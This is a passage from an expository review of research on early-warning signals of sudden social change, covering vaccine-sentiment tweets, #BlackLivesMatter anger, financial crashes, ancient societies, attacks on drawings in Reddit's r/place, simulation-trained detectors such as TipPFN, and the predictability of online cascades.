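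The rise and then fall of the indicators in the Disneyland data is also modest evidence for the model. In simulations, about two-thirds of populations that approached the tipping point and retreated showed this pattern in any given indicator. If the trends before and after an outbreak were as likely to go up as down, a quarter of populations would show it by chance. A single instance of the pattern is therefore about 2.6 times as likely under the model as by chance, and the three indicators are too closely related to count as separate pieces of evidence.

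Changes in public attention could also explain this pattern. If interest in measles grew before the Disneyland outbreak and faded afterwards, the swings in daily tweets would grow and shrink with it, even after the average trend was removed. The coefficient of variation partly guards against this because it divides by the mean, and its rise among Californian pro-vaccine tweets is probably the best evidence in the study. A comparison with a state where attention grew as much but vaccination stayed steady would have been more conclusive. The study's only comparison of that kind was with a simulated population far from its tipping point, whose indicators stayed flat.

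### Learning the signs from simulations

Researchers can train a neural network to recognise approaching tipping points instead of choosing an indicator themselves. Real collapses are too rare to train on, so He and Bauch (2025), in *Forecasting infectious disease outbreak risks from vaccine sentiments on social media*, used simulated ones. Their model of opinion and disease included occasional very large shocks, which resemble sudden bursts of online attention better than shocks drawn from a bell curve do.

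AZoLifeSciences' *Social Media Can Warn of Declining Vaccine Support Before Outbreaks* (2025) describes a training set of 10,000 series that led to a transition and 10,000 that did not, each with 500 readings, or roughly a year and a half of daily data. He and Bauch trained two networks, an LSTM and a ResNet. The LSTM caught 99% of simulated transitions and wrongly flagged 16% of the neutral series, while the ResNet caught 76% and wrongly flagged 3%. Both networks outperformed variance and autocorrelation.

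Half of the test series ended in a transition, which makes precision higher than it would be if transitions were rarer. If only one region in twenty were heading for a transition, the same true and false positive rates would give the LSTM a precision of about 25% and the ResNet about 57%. The test series were also simulated with the same model as the training data, and real opinion may not follow that model.

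The real-world test was much smaller. It used English-language tweets about measles or MMR from before four outbreaks, in California, New York, Washington and British Columbia. The comparison countries were Singapore, Mexico, Argentina and Brazil, which have compulsory vaccination and few measles cases. The estimated probability of a transition generally rose before the outbreaks and stayed low in the comparison countries, apart from brief increases during the Disneyland outbreak. But in British Columbia, which had few tweets, the ResNet's estimate stayed low and the LSTM's rose only during short bursts of discussion, according to AZoLifeSciences.

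Using a comparison group improves on the earlier study and reduces the risk of the prosecutor's fallacy, but these countries differ from the outbreak areas in too many ways. In three of them most people tweet in Spanish or Portuguese, so English tweets are a small and unusual sample. A network could separate the two groups by the volume of English tweets, without detecting any loss of stability. A harder test would use American states that had no outbreak but had similar laws and a similar volume of tweets.

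The University of Waterloo's *Predicting disease outbreaks using social media* describes the areas without outbreaks as comparable. In it, Bauch says the method gave a "much bigger lead time" than statistical analysis of sceptical tweets, but the announcement gives no figure in days. The event being predicted has also changed from a collapse of vaccination to an outbreak. The New York outbreak of 2018 and 2019 started with imported cases in Orthodox Jewish communities, and English-language tweets from the whole state could provide little information about opinion in those communities.

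A tipping point in a disease may also be hard to detect from posts about it. Olajide, Lutscher and Smith? (2026), in *Early-warning signals for infectious diseases with a social-media compartment*, simulated a disease that became steadily more contagious while people posted about it. They generated 300 series for each type of random disturbance and tested whether rising variance or autocorrelation could distinguish the run-up to an actual surge in cases from the period before it. Variance in reported cases did this almost perfectly in some conditions. Variance and autocorrelation in posts did little better than guessing, with AUCs mostly just above 0.5 and at best about 0.62.

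The result hardly changed when only people with reported infections started posts. It means that posts can track an approaching crisis without showing its warning signs. The finding does not refute the vaccine studies, because posts in this model did not affect anyone's behaviour and the tipping point was in the spread of the disease.

### Anger before surges of #BlackLivesMatter

The largest test on posts about a protest movement is a 2025 preprint, *Critical Slowing Down of Societal Anger predicts Peaks of Social Movement Activity*. The researchers used the full archive of #BlackLivesMatter tweets from 2015 to 2020, about 60 million, to test whether anger returned to its usual level more slowly before abrupt peaks in activity. They removed a smoothed trend from the daily level of anger, then calculated the autocorrelation and standard deviation of the remainder in a moving window. The study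 largely avoids the prosecutor's fallacy because it included every day in the record, even the quiet ones. However, the hashtag is a selected case, since few protest hashtags grow into a movement with repeated surges.

One analysis predicted how many days remained until the next surge. Higher autocorrelation went with a shorter wait, as the theory predicts, but a higher standard deviation went with a longer one, the opposite of ordinary slowing down. With a window of about 138 days, which the researchers judged the best compromise, the model explained roughly 22% of the variation in waiting times.

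In a version that analysed day-to-day changes in anger, the average wait for the next surge was 29 days. Raising autocorrelation by one standard deviation shortened the expected wait by three days, and raising variability by the same amount lengthened it by 2.7 days. The number of days since the previous surge had a larger effect than either, at 5.4 days. Some of this larger effect is arithmetic, because each day between two surges adds one to the time since the last and subtracts one from the time to the next.

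The other analysis asked whether a surge occurred at all, which is closer to what someone issuing warnings needs to know.

| Window | Effect of autocorrelation on surge | Effect of variability on surge | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 10 days | −0.35 | 0.05 (not significant) | 0.58 |
| About 39 days | −0.01 (not significant) | −0.04 (not significant) | 0.50 |
| About 138 days | 0.14 | −0.12 | 0.54 |
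| About 168 days | 0.17 | −0.25 | 0.59 |
| About 276 days | −0.01 (not significant) | −0.14 | 0.55 |

A positive number means a higher reading made a surge more likely. The highest AUC among the 28 window lengths was 0.59, and half of the AUCs were below 0.55. Picking the best of 28 after seeing the results also overstates how well a model would perform on new data. The direction of the autocorrelation effect also depends on the window length. In the ten-day window, which had the second-highest AUC, surges followed unusually low autocorrelation, so an analyst who preferred short windows would have drawn the opposite conclusion.

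An AUC of 0.59 is too low for practical warnings. If the scores before surges and in quiet periods follow bell curves of equal width, an analyst who accepts false alarms in 20% of quiet periods would catch about 30% of surges. In the earlier example of a city with ten riots in 100 weeks, the analyst would catch three riots and raise 18 false alarms, a precision of 14%, compared with 10% for warnings issued at random.

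#### Why variability might fall

In the simple model of recovery, variance is s²/(2k), so slower recovery should raise it unless the shocks also shrink. For example, if the recovery rate dropped from 1.0 to 0.5 while variance fell from 0.5 to 0.4, the shocks would have to be 37% smaller. Perhaps anger becomes steadier before a surge because people are already committed and react less to each day's news. The researchers describe the pattern as delayed recovery combined with lower volatility. But *Critical speeding up* had already offered an explanation for both indicators falling, and ordinary slowing down explains both rising. If this third pattern is also accepted as a warning, only one of the four possible combinations would count against a tipping point.

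A change in the number of tweets could also produce the pattern. If each day's anger is an average across tweets, a day with few tweets gives a noisy average. Suppose true anger has a variance of 1 and an autocorrelation of 0.6, and noise adds 1 to the variance. The measured variance is then 2 and the measured autocorrelation 0.3. If the number of tweets doubles, the variance from noise halves, so the measured variance falls to 1.5 and the measured autocorrelation rises to 0.4, even though recovery has not changed. How much this matters for #BlackLivesMatter depends on how many tweets there were on quiet days and how many were copies of the same message. Repeating the analysis with an equal number of distinct tweets from each day would show how much of the pattern comes from tweet volume.

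Average anger did not predict surges over any window from one to 30 days. The researchers conclude that how anger changes over time matters more than how angry people are. The evidence for this is fairly good for waiting times, since average anger explained almost none of their variation. It is weak for whether a surge occurred, because the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio with a 30-day window ran from 0.08 to 20, which is compatible with a large effect in either direction. Autocorrelation also worked best over windows of several months, and the researchers did not test average anger over periods that long.

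#### Whether shuffling is a fair test

Most of the p-values for waiting times were below 0.001, but they were calculated as if nearly 2,000 days were independent observations. The 138-day windows overlap, and only about 14 non-overlapping ones fit in the whole record. The time to the next surge also changes smoothly, falling by one each day until a surge arrives, and two slowly changing series often correlate by chance.

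The researchers therefore ran a second check, in which they shuffled the daily anger readings into random order 100 times, removed the trend again each time and repeated the analysis. Compared with the shuffled data, the effect of autocorrelation was significant at the usual 5% level for 23 of 27 window lengths, but the effect of variability was significant for only seven. The variability result is thus much less secure than its original p-values suggested.

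Shuffling the anger series preserves the dates of the surges and the overlap between windows, which makes it clearly better than ordinary p-values. But it also destroys all memory in the series, so autocorrelation stays close to zero throughout. Real autocorrelation could drift for years as users, news coverage and the platform change. If it happened to be high throughout a year that also happened to have many surges, the analysis would find an association that rested on a single coincidence. A shuffled series would almost never contain such a year, so finding a stronger association in the real data than in shuffled data shows that anger has some structure over time, but not that the structure is connected to surges.

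A stronger test would shift the whole anger record by a random number of days, moving whatever runs off the end back to the beginning. This would preserve how anger carries over from day to day and how the surges are spaced, while breaking only the alignment between the two. With about 14 independent windows, the reported effect would be much less likely to pass this test. An even better test would fit the model on the first few years and predict surges in the remaining ones.

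Removing the trend raises a separate problem. A smoothed curve usually draws on days both before and after each reading, so data from the surge itself can affect the readings that are supposed to predict it. When the trend was not removed, the share of variation explained at about 140 days fell from 22% to 6%. Autocorrelation then had no clear effect in most windows shorter than 100 days, and in the longest windows surges followed higher variability instead of lower. The version based on day-to-day changes does not use later data. Autocorrelation still had an effect in that version, although the model explained only about 9% of the variation. The finding that anger recovers more slowly before surges is therefore more robust than the finding of lower variability, which may owe a good deal to how the researchers prepared the data.

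#### From surges to protests

These results concern surges in tweets. For 221 days in 2015, the researchers could compare daily tweet counts with independent estimates of protest size. The correlation was 0.23, so tweet counts accounted for about 5% of the variation in protest size. The protest figures were incomplete, which would tend to weaken the correlation, but even a good forecast of surges would be little help in estimating how many people were in the streets.

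Many of the surges probably had causes that earlier tweets could not reveal. Peng, Budak and Romero note in *Event-Driven Analysis of Crowd Dynamics in the Black Lives Matter Online Social Movement* that critical offline events drive most online activism, and study police violence as one such event. If anger takes longer to return to its usual level, that might still indicate how strongly people would react to a police killing. Comparing killings that set off a surge with killings that did not would test this directly and separate the effect of the movement's state from the effect of the shock.

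### Markets and ancient societies

Financial markets should be easier to test because they have long daily records and crashes with clear dates. In *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical Transitions*, Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues (2016) examined three American and two European share indexes before major crashes of the past century. They found no slowing down, but variability rose strongly in all five markets. Larger shocks would produce this pattern if markets still recovered from them at the same rate, and the researchers concluded that crashes were probably jumps caused by growing noise. They also warned that rising variability could give false alarms.

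Diks, Hommes and Wang (2019) got slightly more favourable results in *Critical slowing down as an early warning signal for financial crises?* They found some evidence of slowing down before the crash of October 1987, but mixed and insignificant results for the Asian crisis of 1997, the end of the dot-com boom and the crisis of 2008. Markets may be a special case, because traders can profit from any predictable pattern in prices and tend to remove it by doing so. Still, it is awkward for the theory that variability rose without autocorrelation in the markets, while the reverse happened in the #BlackLivesMatter tweets.

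Autocorrelation and variance rose together more often in archaeological records. *European Neolithic societies showed early warning signals of population collapse* (Downey, Haas and Shennan, 2016) used the number of radiocarbon dates from each period as a rough measure of population. In seven of nine regions, both indicators increased before the population fell. However, radiocarbon dating can only place each find within a range of decades or centuries, which makes neighbouring periods look alike even if the population was changing.

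Tree rings can date a timber to the year someone felled it. Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2021), in *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies*, used timbers from the American Southwest to track building activity year by year. Building activity recovered more slowly from disturbances before several of the upheavals in which people abandoned their settlements and changed how they lived.

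Both archaeological studies chose societies because they were known to have collapsed or changed, so the prosecutor's fallacy applies to them too. They still meet the theory's requirements better than most platform data, because conditions worsened over generations and the records cover centuries. Of the events that platforms might help to anticipate, a slow loss of confidence in vaccines is the most similar to these cases.

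## Thousands of transitions in an online game

Researchers who studied posts, markets and ancient villages had few events to study, and often chose cases where they already knew something had happened. An online drawing game called r/place, which the discussion site Reddit ran in 2017, 2022 and 2023, avoids both problems. Reddit published a record of every move. Players made thousands of drawings on one canvas under the same rules, and rivals suddenly overran some and left others alone, so researchers can count false alarms as well as correct warnings.

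### The game

Reddit opened a blank canvas on which any registered user could change the colour of one pixel every five minutes. Reddit stated no goal. Müller and Winters (2018), in *Compression in cultural evolution*, quote the message Reddit posted in 2017, which ended: "Individually you can create something. Together you can create something more." A single player would need a week to fill 2,000 pixels, and the 2022 event lasted three and a half days, so players formed groups, many of them from existing online communities, to make drawings and defend them. Space was limited, so groups also attacked each other's work.

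The best study of these attacks is *Interpretable Early Warnings using Machine Learning in an Online Game-experiment* (Falmagne, Stephenson and Levin, 2026). It uses data from the 2022 event, in which 10.4 million people made 160 million changes, and the 2023 event, in which 8.6 million people made 134 million. The researchers found the drawings using the Atlas, a map that volunteers compiled after each event. The Atlas lists about 10,900 drawings for 2022 and 6,700 for 2023, with the outline, dates and community behind each one.

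Software could not easily have replaced the volunteers. *How Millions Coordinate at Scale* (2024) tested several ways of finding the outlines automatically in the 2017 record, and the most accurate scored 0.58 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. But the volunteers made the Atlas in hindsight, so it may leave out drawings that vanished before anyone thought them worth recording.

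### From pixels to a prediction

Falmagne and colleagues first described the state of a drawing with a single number, the share of its pixels that currently differ from a reference image. In the reference image, each pixel has the colour it held longest over the previous three hours.

A transition occurs when that share exceeds 35% and is at least six times its own average over the previous three hours. For example, a 1,000-pixel flag that usually has 30 wrong pixels would be in transition once it had more than 350. The first condition ensures that the change is large, and the second ensures that it is sudden. The episode still counts if the drawing's defenders restore it an hour later.

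The researchers then calculated 19 measurements for every drawing at five-minute intervals. These included the share of changes that were attacks, the share of players who were newcomers, how quickly defenders repaired attacked pixels, and how complex the image was. To include past activity, they also gave the model averages of each measurement for periods within the previous seven hours. These periods were five or ten minutes long for the most recent past and 75 minutes long for the oldest part. They added a few facts, such as the drawing's size and age, and dropped the least useful numbers, which left 175 numbers for each moment. The 2022 data contained 1.53 million moments from about 6,300 drawings.

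The model used these numbers to predict the time until the next transition. If none was coming within 12 hours, the researchers set the correct answer to 12 hours. They gave more weight to errors close to a transition because they did not expect to predict anything more than a few hours ahead.

The model consists of decision trees. Each tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions, such as whether attacks made up more than a certain share of recent changes, and ends in a number. Gradient boosting, the training method, adds trees one at a time, each correcting some of the error left by the earlier ones. Falmagne and colleagues used 160 trees, each up to eight questions deep. A manager would choose a threshold and issue a warning whenever the predicted time fell below it.

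### Keeping the answer out of the data

A model can score well on past data by relying on clues that would not exist in live use. Falmagne and colleagues found one such clue in early versions of their model. Because a transition had to be six times the recent average, it could only follow a calm period, and the model learned to treat calm as a warning. They fixed this by keeping only moments that followed a calm period, whether or not a transition came next.

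Another clue came from patches of canvas where several small drawings met before a single large one replaced them. These patches were in the data only because a listed drawing eventually appeared there, so any sign that a patch contained several small drawings also revealed that a large one would replace them. Someone watching live would not have known to monitor that area. The researchers removed these cases, and performance rose substantially when they put them back as a check.

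They also put all the moments from any one drawing in either the training data (80% of moments) or the test data, so that the model was not tested on drawings it had been trained on. They removed near-duplicate drawings and the closing phase of each event, when Reddit let players use only white or grey.

These precautions may have made a large difference to the reported false positive rate. An earlier conference abstract, *Interpretable Early Warning Signals in Large Human Groups* (Falmagne and Stephenson, 2024), reported detecting half of the transitions within 20 minutes at a false positive rate of 0.6%. In the published paper, the rate is 3.6%. Other changes to the method could account for part of the increase, but anyone who had planned around the first figure would have faced six times as many false alarms as expected.

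The evaluation still has weaknesses. The researchers adjusted the model's settings partly by looking at the test data, although they drew a new random split late in the work to limit the effect. The same attack could also hit two neighbouring drawings, and a random split can put one in the training data and the other in the test data.

Testing on a different event avoids both problems. When Falmagne and colleagues trained the model on the whole 2022 event and tested it on the 2023 event, performance dropped only slightly, even though the later event had a different canvas, more bots and better-prepared communities. This is stronger evidence than any in the studies of past posts, although both events were the same game on the same site.

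### How well it worked

The AUC was 0.835 for transitions within 20 minutes and 0.698 for transitions within six hours. The best AUC in the #BlackLivesMatter study was 0.59. At the threshold that gave the 3.6% false positive rate, the model caught half of the moments within 20 minutes of a transition. The paper describes this as detecting half of the transitions, but each transition has about four such moments, so the share of transitions with at least one warning could be higher.

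Only 0.3% of moments fell within 20 minutes of a transition, which means the 2022 data had a little over 1,000 transitions. Because such moments are so rare, a false positive rate of 3.6% gives a precision of about 4%, or 24 false warnings for every correct one. A drawing that nobody attacked would trigger a warning at about ten of the 288 five-minute steps in a day. Some of the false warnings were just early, since a warning 30 minutes before a transition counts as false when the limit is 20.

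Repeated warnings would also annoy whoever received them, so the researchers tested a version that has to wait after each warning before issuing another. They gave more credit for earlier warnings within the time limit. Performance fell significantly, but the 20-minute warnings remained better than chance.

The model is better at ranking drawings by danger than at predicting times, which are not reliable as a countdown. Twenty minutes before a transition, the most common prediction was 54 minutes. Six hours before, it was 3 hours 25 minutes. When no transition was coming, it was 3 hours 42 minutes instead of 12 hours.

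#### Transitions that the model missed

The researchers also calculated a separate AUC for each of 139 test transitions with enough data, to measure how well the model distinguished the last minutes before a transition from earlier moments in the same drawing.

| Time limit | Transitions with an AUC above 0.8 | Transitions with an AUC of 0.5 or less |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 41% | 27% |
| 1 hour | 27% | 38% |

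The last column probably understates how many transitions were unpredictable. A transition with no warning sign would still have an AUC above 0.5 about half the time by chance. If roughly half of all transitions had no usable sign 20 minutes ahead and the rest had a clear one, about a quarter would have an AUC at or below 0.5, which is close to the observed 27%.

When Falmagne and colleagues added measurements of where on a drawing the changes occurred and how its shapes moved, performance stayed the same or got slightly worse. They suggest that some attacks were unpredictable human decisions. Many groups organised through chat servers and video streams, so a plan to attack might have been obvious there without showing on the canvas.

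#### Detecting an attack or forecasting one

In the terms used for riots, a 20-minute warning may also be closer to detecting an event than to forecasting one. The warning time is measured up to the moment when 35% of the pixels are wrong, and an attack can take a while to get that far. If 15% are already wrong and the number is climbing, the attack is under way and the model is predicting that it will succeed. The warning could still be useful to the defenders, who can each change four pixels in 20 minutes and call for help.

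The six-hour result is less open to this objection, but the model may partly be identifying drawings that are easy targets, such as simple ones, rather than predicting when someone will attack them. This can raise the overall AUC, which compares moments from different drawings. Researchers could separate the two abilities by testing the model on moments when nearly all of a drawing's pixels were still correct and comparing each drawing only with itself.

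#### The gap to variance and autocorrelation

The model far outperformed every standard indicator at every time limit. The best indicator was the trend in variance, measured with Kendall's tau, which did better than autocorrelation alone.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the theory of critical slowing down. Variance and autocorrelation are defined for numbers, and colours have no order, so Falmagne and colleagues had to invent substitutes. For variance, they took the share of pixels that changed between successive snapshots, squared it, and averaged the result over 50 minutes. The model also used 175 numbers, while each standard indicator used only one. Training the same trees on only the measurements related to slowing down would show how much of the gap comes from the theory's limits and how much from using a single number.

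### What came before a transition

The researchers used SHAP, which divides each prediction into contributions from the individual inputs, to find out what the model had learned. They grouped the results into 12 patterns. Drawings close to a transition tended to have a lot of recent activity, attackers who outnumbered or outpaced the defenders, and many newly arrived players. The risk was also higher for simple images, drawings that their own community had stopped changing, and drawings whose players acted without much coordination.

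A history of heavy attacks on a drawing was a warning sign, but so was a fairly quiet history, perhaps because neglected drawings attracted opportunists. Very low activity was a sign of safety, possibly because nobody cared enough to attack. An analyst who assumed that danger always rises with activity, or always falls, would therefore have been wrong about many drawings.

These descriptions involve some guesswork. A pixel that stays in a new colour for hours could be unrepaired damage or a popular improvement, and the data do not show which. SHAP also shows only what the model relied on, which may not be what caused the transition.

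#### Slowing down and speeding up together

Slower recovery was a strong warning sign very close to a transition. But half an hour to an hour earlier, defenders often repaired damage faster than usual, which was a milder sign. An even stronger speed-up appeared in the most recent data, but only when the definition of a transition required a very calm period beforehand, so Falmagne and colleagues dismissed it as a side effect of their definition. The milder speed-up remained when they changed the definition.

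They used a small model to show how both could happen. Let f be the share of pixels that are wrong and n the number of defenders:

df/dt = −r n f/(f + f₀) + A(1 − f^β)

dn/dt = R(f − f^α) − L n/(n + n₀)

In the first equation, defenders repair damage at a rate that depends on their number, and attackers cause new damage at rate A. The constant f₀ is a low level of damage that defenders barely notice. In the second equation, damage brings in new defenders at rate R until the drawing is nearly lost and defenders give up. Defenders also leave at rate L, except for a loyal core of about n₀.

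If recruitment slowly weakens, repairs slow down, variance rises, and the drawing eventually collapses. This is ordinary critical slowing down. If attacks slowly increase, recruitment keeps up and the drawing survives. But if attacks increase too suddenly for recruitment to keep up, the new defenders arrive too late and the drawing collapses, even though there are more defenders than before and they are repairing each wrong pixel faster.

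In the second case, variance around the recent average falls because repairs are quick, but variance around the original image can rise because the drawing is moving away from that image. Two analysts using different baselines could therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same data. The #BlackLivesMatter study, where variability fell before surges, might have the same ambiguity.

### From drawings to societies

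The r/place results show that sudden collective change can be partly predicted from records of behaviour, given enough examples, but societies don't provide enough. The model learned from about a thousand transitions in one event, whereas someone forecasting civil war has a handful of new cases a year, each in a different country.

It is also unclear what would replace the reference image. Anyone can see a drawing's normal state, and its distance from that state can be measured by counting pixels. There is no agreed way to measure how far a country is from its normal state, or even to decide which group of people to watch.

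The rules of r/place also stayed nearly constant. Players could do only one thing, at a fixed pace, and although Reddit added space and colours, these changes mattered little to any single drawing. On ordinary platforms, companies change what users see and can do, and people move to other services, so a model trained on one year's behaviour might not work the next.

Finally, players risked nothing by attacking. They had no reason for the preference falsification that Kuran described, so their actions reflected their intentions fairly accurately. The most transferable finding may be that small choices about which moments to include can greatly change a system's apparent false positive rate.

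### Detectors trained on simulated transitions

The vaccine detector that He and Bauch trained on simulated opinion belongs to a line of work that began with *Deep learning for early warning signals of tipping points* (Bury, Sujith and colleagues, 2021).

The idea depends on the mathematical result that complicated systems behave more simply as they approach certain tipping points, in one of only a few possible ways. Near one type, the fold, a small displacement y changes at the rate −2√r·y − y². The usual indicators rely only on the first term. As r falls, that term weakens and the swings grow, so the second term starts to matter. It pushes y downwards whether y is positive or negative, which makes the swings lopsided. Other types of tipping point produce different patterns, which a neural network might learn to recognise.

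Bury and colleagues generated random pairs of equations and simulated them with random shocks. Some simulations approached a fold. Others approached a Hopf bifurcation, where a steady system starts to oscillate, or a transcritical bifurcation, where two resting points meet and exchange stability. The rest approached no tipping point. They trained the network to sort series into these four groups from the data before the transition. On simulations not used in training, its F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) was 88% with 1,500 readings and 84% with 500.

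Bury and colleagues then tested the network on systems outside the training set. These included models of predators and prey, a model of disease and vaccine opinion, records of past climates, oxygen loss in the Mediterranean, and an air duct of the kind Pavithran and Sujith heated. The network clearly beat variance and autocorrelation in six of eight comparisons and roughly matched the better of them in the other two. But they chose the real records because earlier researchers had reported slowing down in them. The network has an advantage where warning signs exist, but this test could not show how it would perform on a transition without them.

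Dablander and Bury (2022), in *Deep learning for tipping points*, pointed out that preparing the data is another source of error. Deb, Sidheekh and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning methods trained on simple models can predict critical transitions*, extended the approach to abrupt climate change and collapsing animal populations. Zhuge, Li and Chen (2025), in *Deep learning for predicting the occurrence of tipping points*, trained a network to predict when a tipping point will arrive, even from irregular readings. Their network also needs data on the slowly changing condition that drives the system, which usually can't be measured for a society.

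#### Learning from a few examples

TipPFN, a newer detector, can use past episodes from a real system as examples without being retrained. Sevinchan, Roesch and colleagues (2026), in *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems*, trained it on about 3.7 million exercises drawn from simulated systems. In each exercise, it received up to three complete series from a system, labelled with their distance from the tipping point, and had to estimate that distance for a new series from the same system. The distance runs from 1 (far away) to 0 (at the tipping point).

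The table shows the average AUC for telling series that led to a transition from those that did not.

| Test | Variance | Bury and colleagues' network | TipPFN, no examples | TipPFN, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated fold | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Simulated disease and vaccine opinion | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Simulated ocean current, forced too fast | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.91 |
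| Extinction of water fleas | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Oscillations in an experimental duct | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Epileptic seizures | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| All 15 tests | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.84 |

The ocean-current scores of 0.10 to 0.27 are much worse than guessing because the detectors rated the runs that tipped as safer than the runs that didn't. TipPFN ranked them correctly only after it was given examples. On seizures, no method was better than chance. On the duct, Bury and colleagues' network did well when it tested only for the correct type of tipping point, and TipPFN improved when its examples included transitions.

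Some of TipPFN's lead on simulated data came from extra measurements that indirectly revealed how far the driving condition had moved. The main test also used series of 128 readings or fewer, which were stretched or padded for Bury and colleagues' network because it was built for at least 500. When each rival was given inputs of the length it was designed for, TipPFN still led on six of eight systems.

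TipPFN's reliance on examples is a bigger problem for social forecasting. Its performance fell when the examples came from a different version of the same simulated system, and two revolutions differ far more than those versions did. Sevinchan and colleagues also report that, with no examples, TipPFN detected instability in a power grid two minutes before a failure became apparent. But they tested this on a single record known to end in a blackout, so the result doesn't show how often TipPFN would raise false alarms.

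None of the real recordings in the table comes from human society. He and Bauch did test their method on real social data, including controls in which no transition occurred, but the controls were poorly matched. Falmagne and colleagues doubt more generally that a network trained on simulations can find signs that the simulations don't contain.

Researchers could use the game data to compare TipPFN fairly with the boosted trees. They would give TipPFN the share of wrong pixels in each drawing, with a few earlier transitions as examples, and test both methods on the same drawings. TipPFN's 128 readings would cover less than 11 hours of play. A network that needs 500 readings would require almost 42 hours of data from a drawing, half of the 2022 event, before it could give its first warning.

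## From spreading online to protest offline

Unlike the attacks on r/place, a protest takes place away from the platform, so a warning drawn from posts depends on the call to protest continuing to spread and on the people who pass it on turning up. Researchers know much more about the spreading, because platforms log every repost but nobody keeps a register of marchers. *Social Networks and Protest Participation* (Larson, Nagler and colleagues, 2019) is a rare exception because it uses data on both Twitter connections and actual attendance at the 2015 Charlie Hebdo protest in Paris.

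### Will a cascade double?

Very few posts spread far, so a model that always predicts a post will stay small is nearly always right but never gives a useful warning. *Can Cascades be Predicted?* (Cheng, Adamic and colleagues, 2014) avoids this problem by taking cascades that have reached k reposts and predicting whether each will grow beyond the group's median final size. Half of them do, so random guessing would be right about half the time.

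The median turns out to have a simple value. On Facebook, which supplied the data, cascade sizes roughly followed a power law: of the cascades that reach k reposts, a share (k/x)^(α − 1) go on to reach x. Setting that share to one half gives

x = k × 2^(1/(α − 1))

The exponent α was close to 2, so the median was about 2k. In effect, the model had to predict whether a cascade would double in size.

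Cheng and colleagues followed 150,572 public Facebook photos for 28 days. Users had uploaded the photos in June 2013, and each had at least five reposts. Using data up to the fifth repost, their model predicted whether a photo would reach ten.

| Information given to the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Everything | 79.5% |
| Timing of reposts and views only | 78.0% |
| The people who reposted only | 73.0% |
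| Everything except timing | 72.2% |
| Shape of the cascade and its network only | 67.1% |
| The original poster only | 63.7% |
| The photo and its caption only | 55.8% |

The pace of the most recent reposts alone gave an accuracy of 73%, nearly as high as the full data. Positive or negative words in the caption did no better than chance, though simple word counts are a crude way to analyze a caption.

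Cheng and colleagues accurately describe this as tracking a cascade, since the prediction starts only after a post has been reposted five times and covers only the next doubling. A call to protest with five reposts must double ten times to reach about 5,000. By the same power law, roughly one in a thousand would reach that size, and a good forecast of the first doubling does little to identify which one.

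Among cascades that eventually reached at least 100 reposts, prediction accuracy rose linearly with the number of reposts observed. Waiting therefore improves a prediction, but most of the gain does not come early, so an official faces a trade-off between certainty and time at every stage.

Predictions were also more accurate for cascades started by pages (the accounts of companies, brands and celebrities) than for those started by individuals, at above 80% versus slightly under 70%. A march called by a large union probably resembles the first kind, while an angry call from an unknown person probably resembles the second. The spontaneous events for which warning is most needed may therefore be harder to track.

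Accuracy is higher on some easier or less comparable tasks. *Modeling Morphology of Social Network Cascades* (Shafiq and Liu, 2013) used the shape of a Twitter cascade's first links to predict whether it would pass a fixed size, and was right more than 90% of the time. But that size was not the median, and most cascades stay small, so always predicting "small" would be right more than half the time.

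### Before the first repost

A forecast made weeks ahead can't use early growth, because nothing has started growing. *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (Martin, Hofman and colleagues, 2016) calls the use of early growth "peeking" and tests how well retweets can be predicted without it. The researchers collected 852 million tweets from February 2015 that linked to popular English-language sites, and tried to predict each tweet's retweet count using only information available before it was posted. They trained their models on the first three weeks of the month and tested them on the last.

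R² measures the share of the variation in cascade size that a model explains. Models that used only information about the content had an R² below 0.05. Basic facts about the user, such as the number of followers, brought it close to 0.2. Adding the average number of retweets the user had received in the past raised it to 0.42, and to 0.48 for the tweets with the most complete data. This average alone predicted cascade size almost as well as all the information combined.

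More than half the variation was left over, and there are two possible reasons. The models may have lacked information that would have helped, or identical posts may simply have different fates. To separate the two, suppose a perfect model knew everything about a post and its author that could affect its spread. Its score would be

R² = 1 − (variance among identical posts) / (variance among all posts)

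If the variance among all posts were 100 and the variance among identical posts were 40, no model could explain more than 60% of the variance. Better data can bring a real model closer to this limit but can't raise the limit.

No two real posts are identical, so Martin and colleagues estimated the ceiling on prediction by simulation. They built a network of 7 million artificial users and let posts spread through it like an infection. Each post had a reproduction number, the average number of further shares that one share produces. They ran 8 billion cascades and scored a predictor that knew the reproduction number and the starting user exactly. When all posts had the same reproduction number, set to match Twitter, the ceiling was 0.93. When the reproduction number averaged 0.2 and varied by 15% between posts, the ceiling dropped to 0.60.

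This result is surprising because differences between posts should give a predictor more information. The likely explanation is that more contagious posts produce larger cascades, whose sizes also vary far more by chance. Small errors in the predictor's estimate similarly reduced accuracy. With an average reproduction number of 0.3, R² fell from 0.8 to below 0.6 as the error grew from 20% to 30%.

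These ceilings come from one simple model of contagion, and R² gives great weight to a few enormous cascades. For real tweets, Martin and colleagues attribute much of the remaining variation to chance because adding more information stopped improving their predictions. But the predictions would also have stopped improving if all the added information missed the same factor, such as other news that hour. Their models included a link's topic and source, while a current language model could also use the article's text. The exact limit is therefore uncertain, although it seems very unlikely to be close to 1.

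### The same song, the same photo

In the Music Lab experiment, published in 2006, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts divided visitors to a music website into separate groups. They offered each group the same songs and let people see how often earlier members of their own group had downloaded each one. Songs that became hits in one group did much less well in others. Because the songs were the same, the difference came from who happened to choose first rather than from quality.

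Cheng and colleagues found a natural version of this experiment in 983 sets of identical photos that several people had uploaded separately. Within a typical set, one or a few copies got most of the reposts. The average Gini coefficient was 0.79, on a scale where 0 means all copies did equally well and values near 1 mean a single copy got almost all the reposts. Yet after the first few reposts of ten copies, their model correctly predicted about half the time which copy would get the most, compared with one time in ten for a random guess.

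A photo's success can be nearly unpredictable in advance but fairly predictable soon after it starts to spread. The same is probably true of grievances. If people in ten cities have the same complaint about rents or policing, an analyst probably can't tell from the complaint which city will produce a movement, but may be able to detect a movement once it starts to grow.

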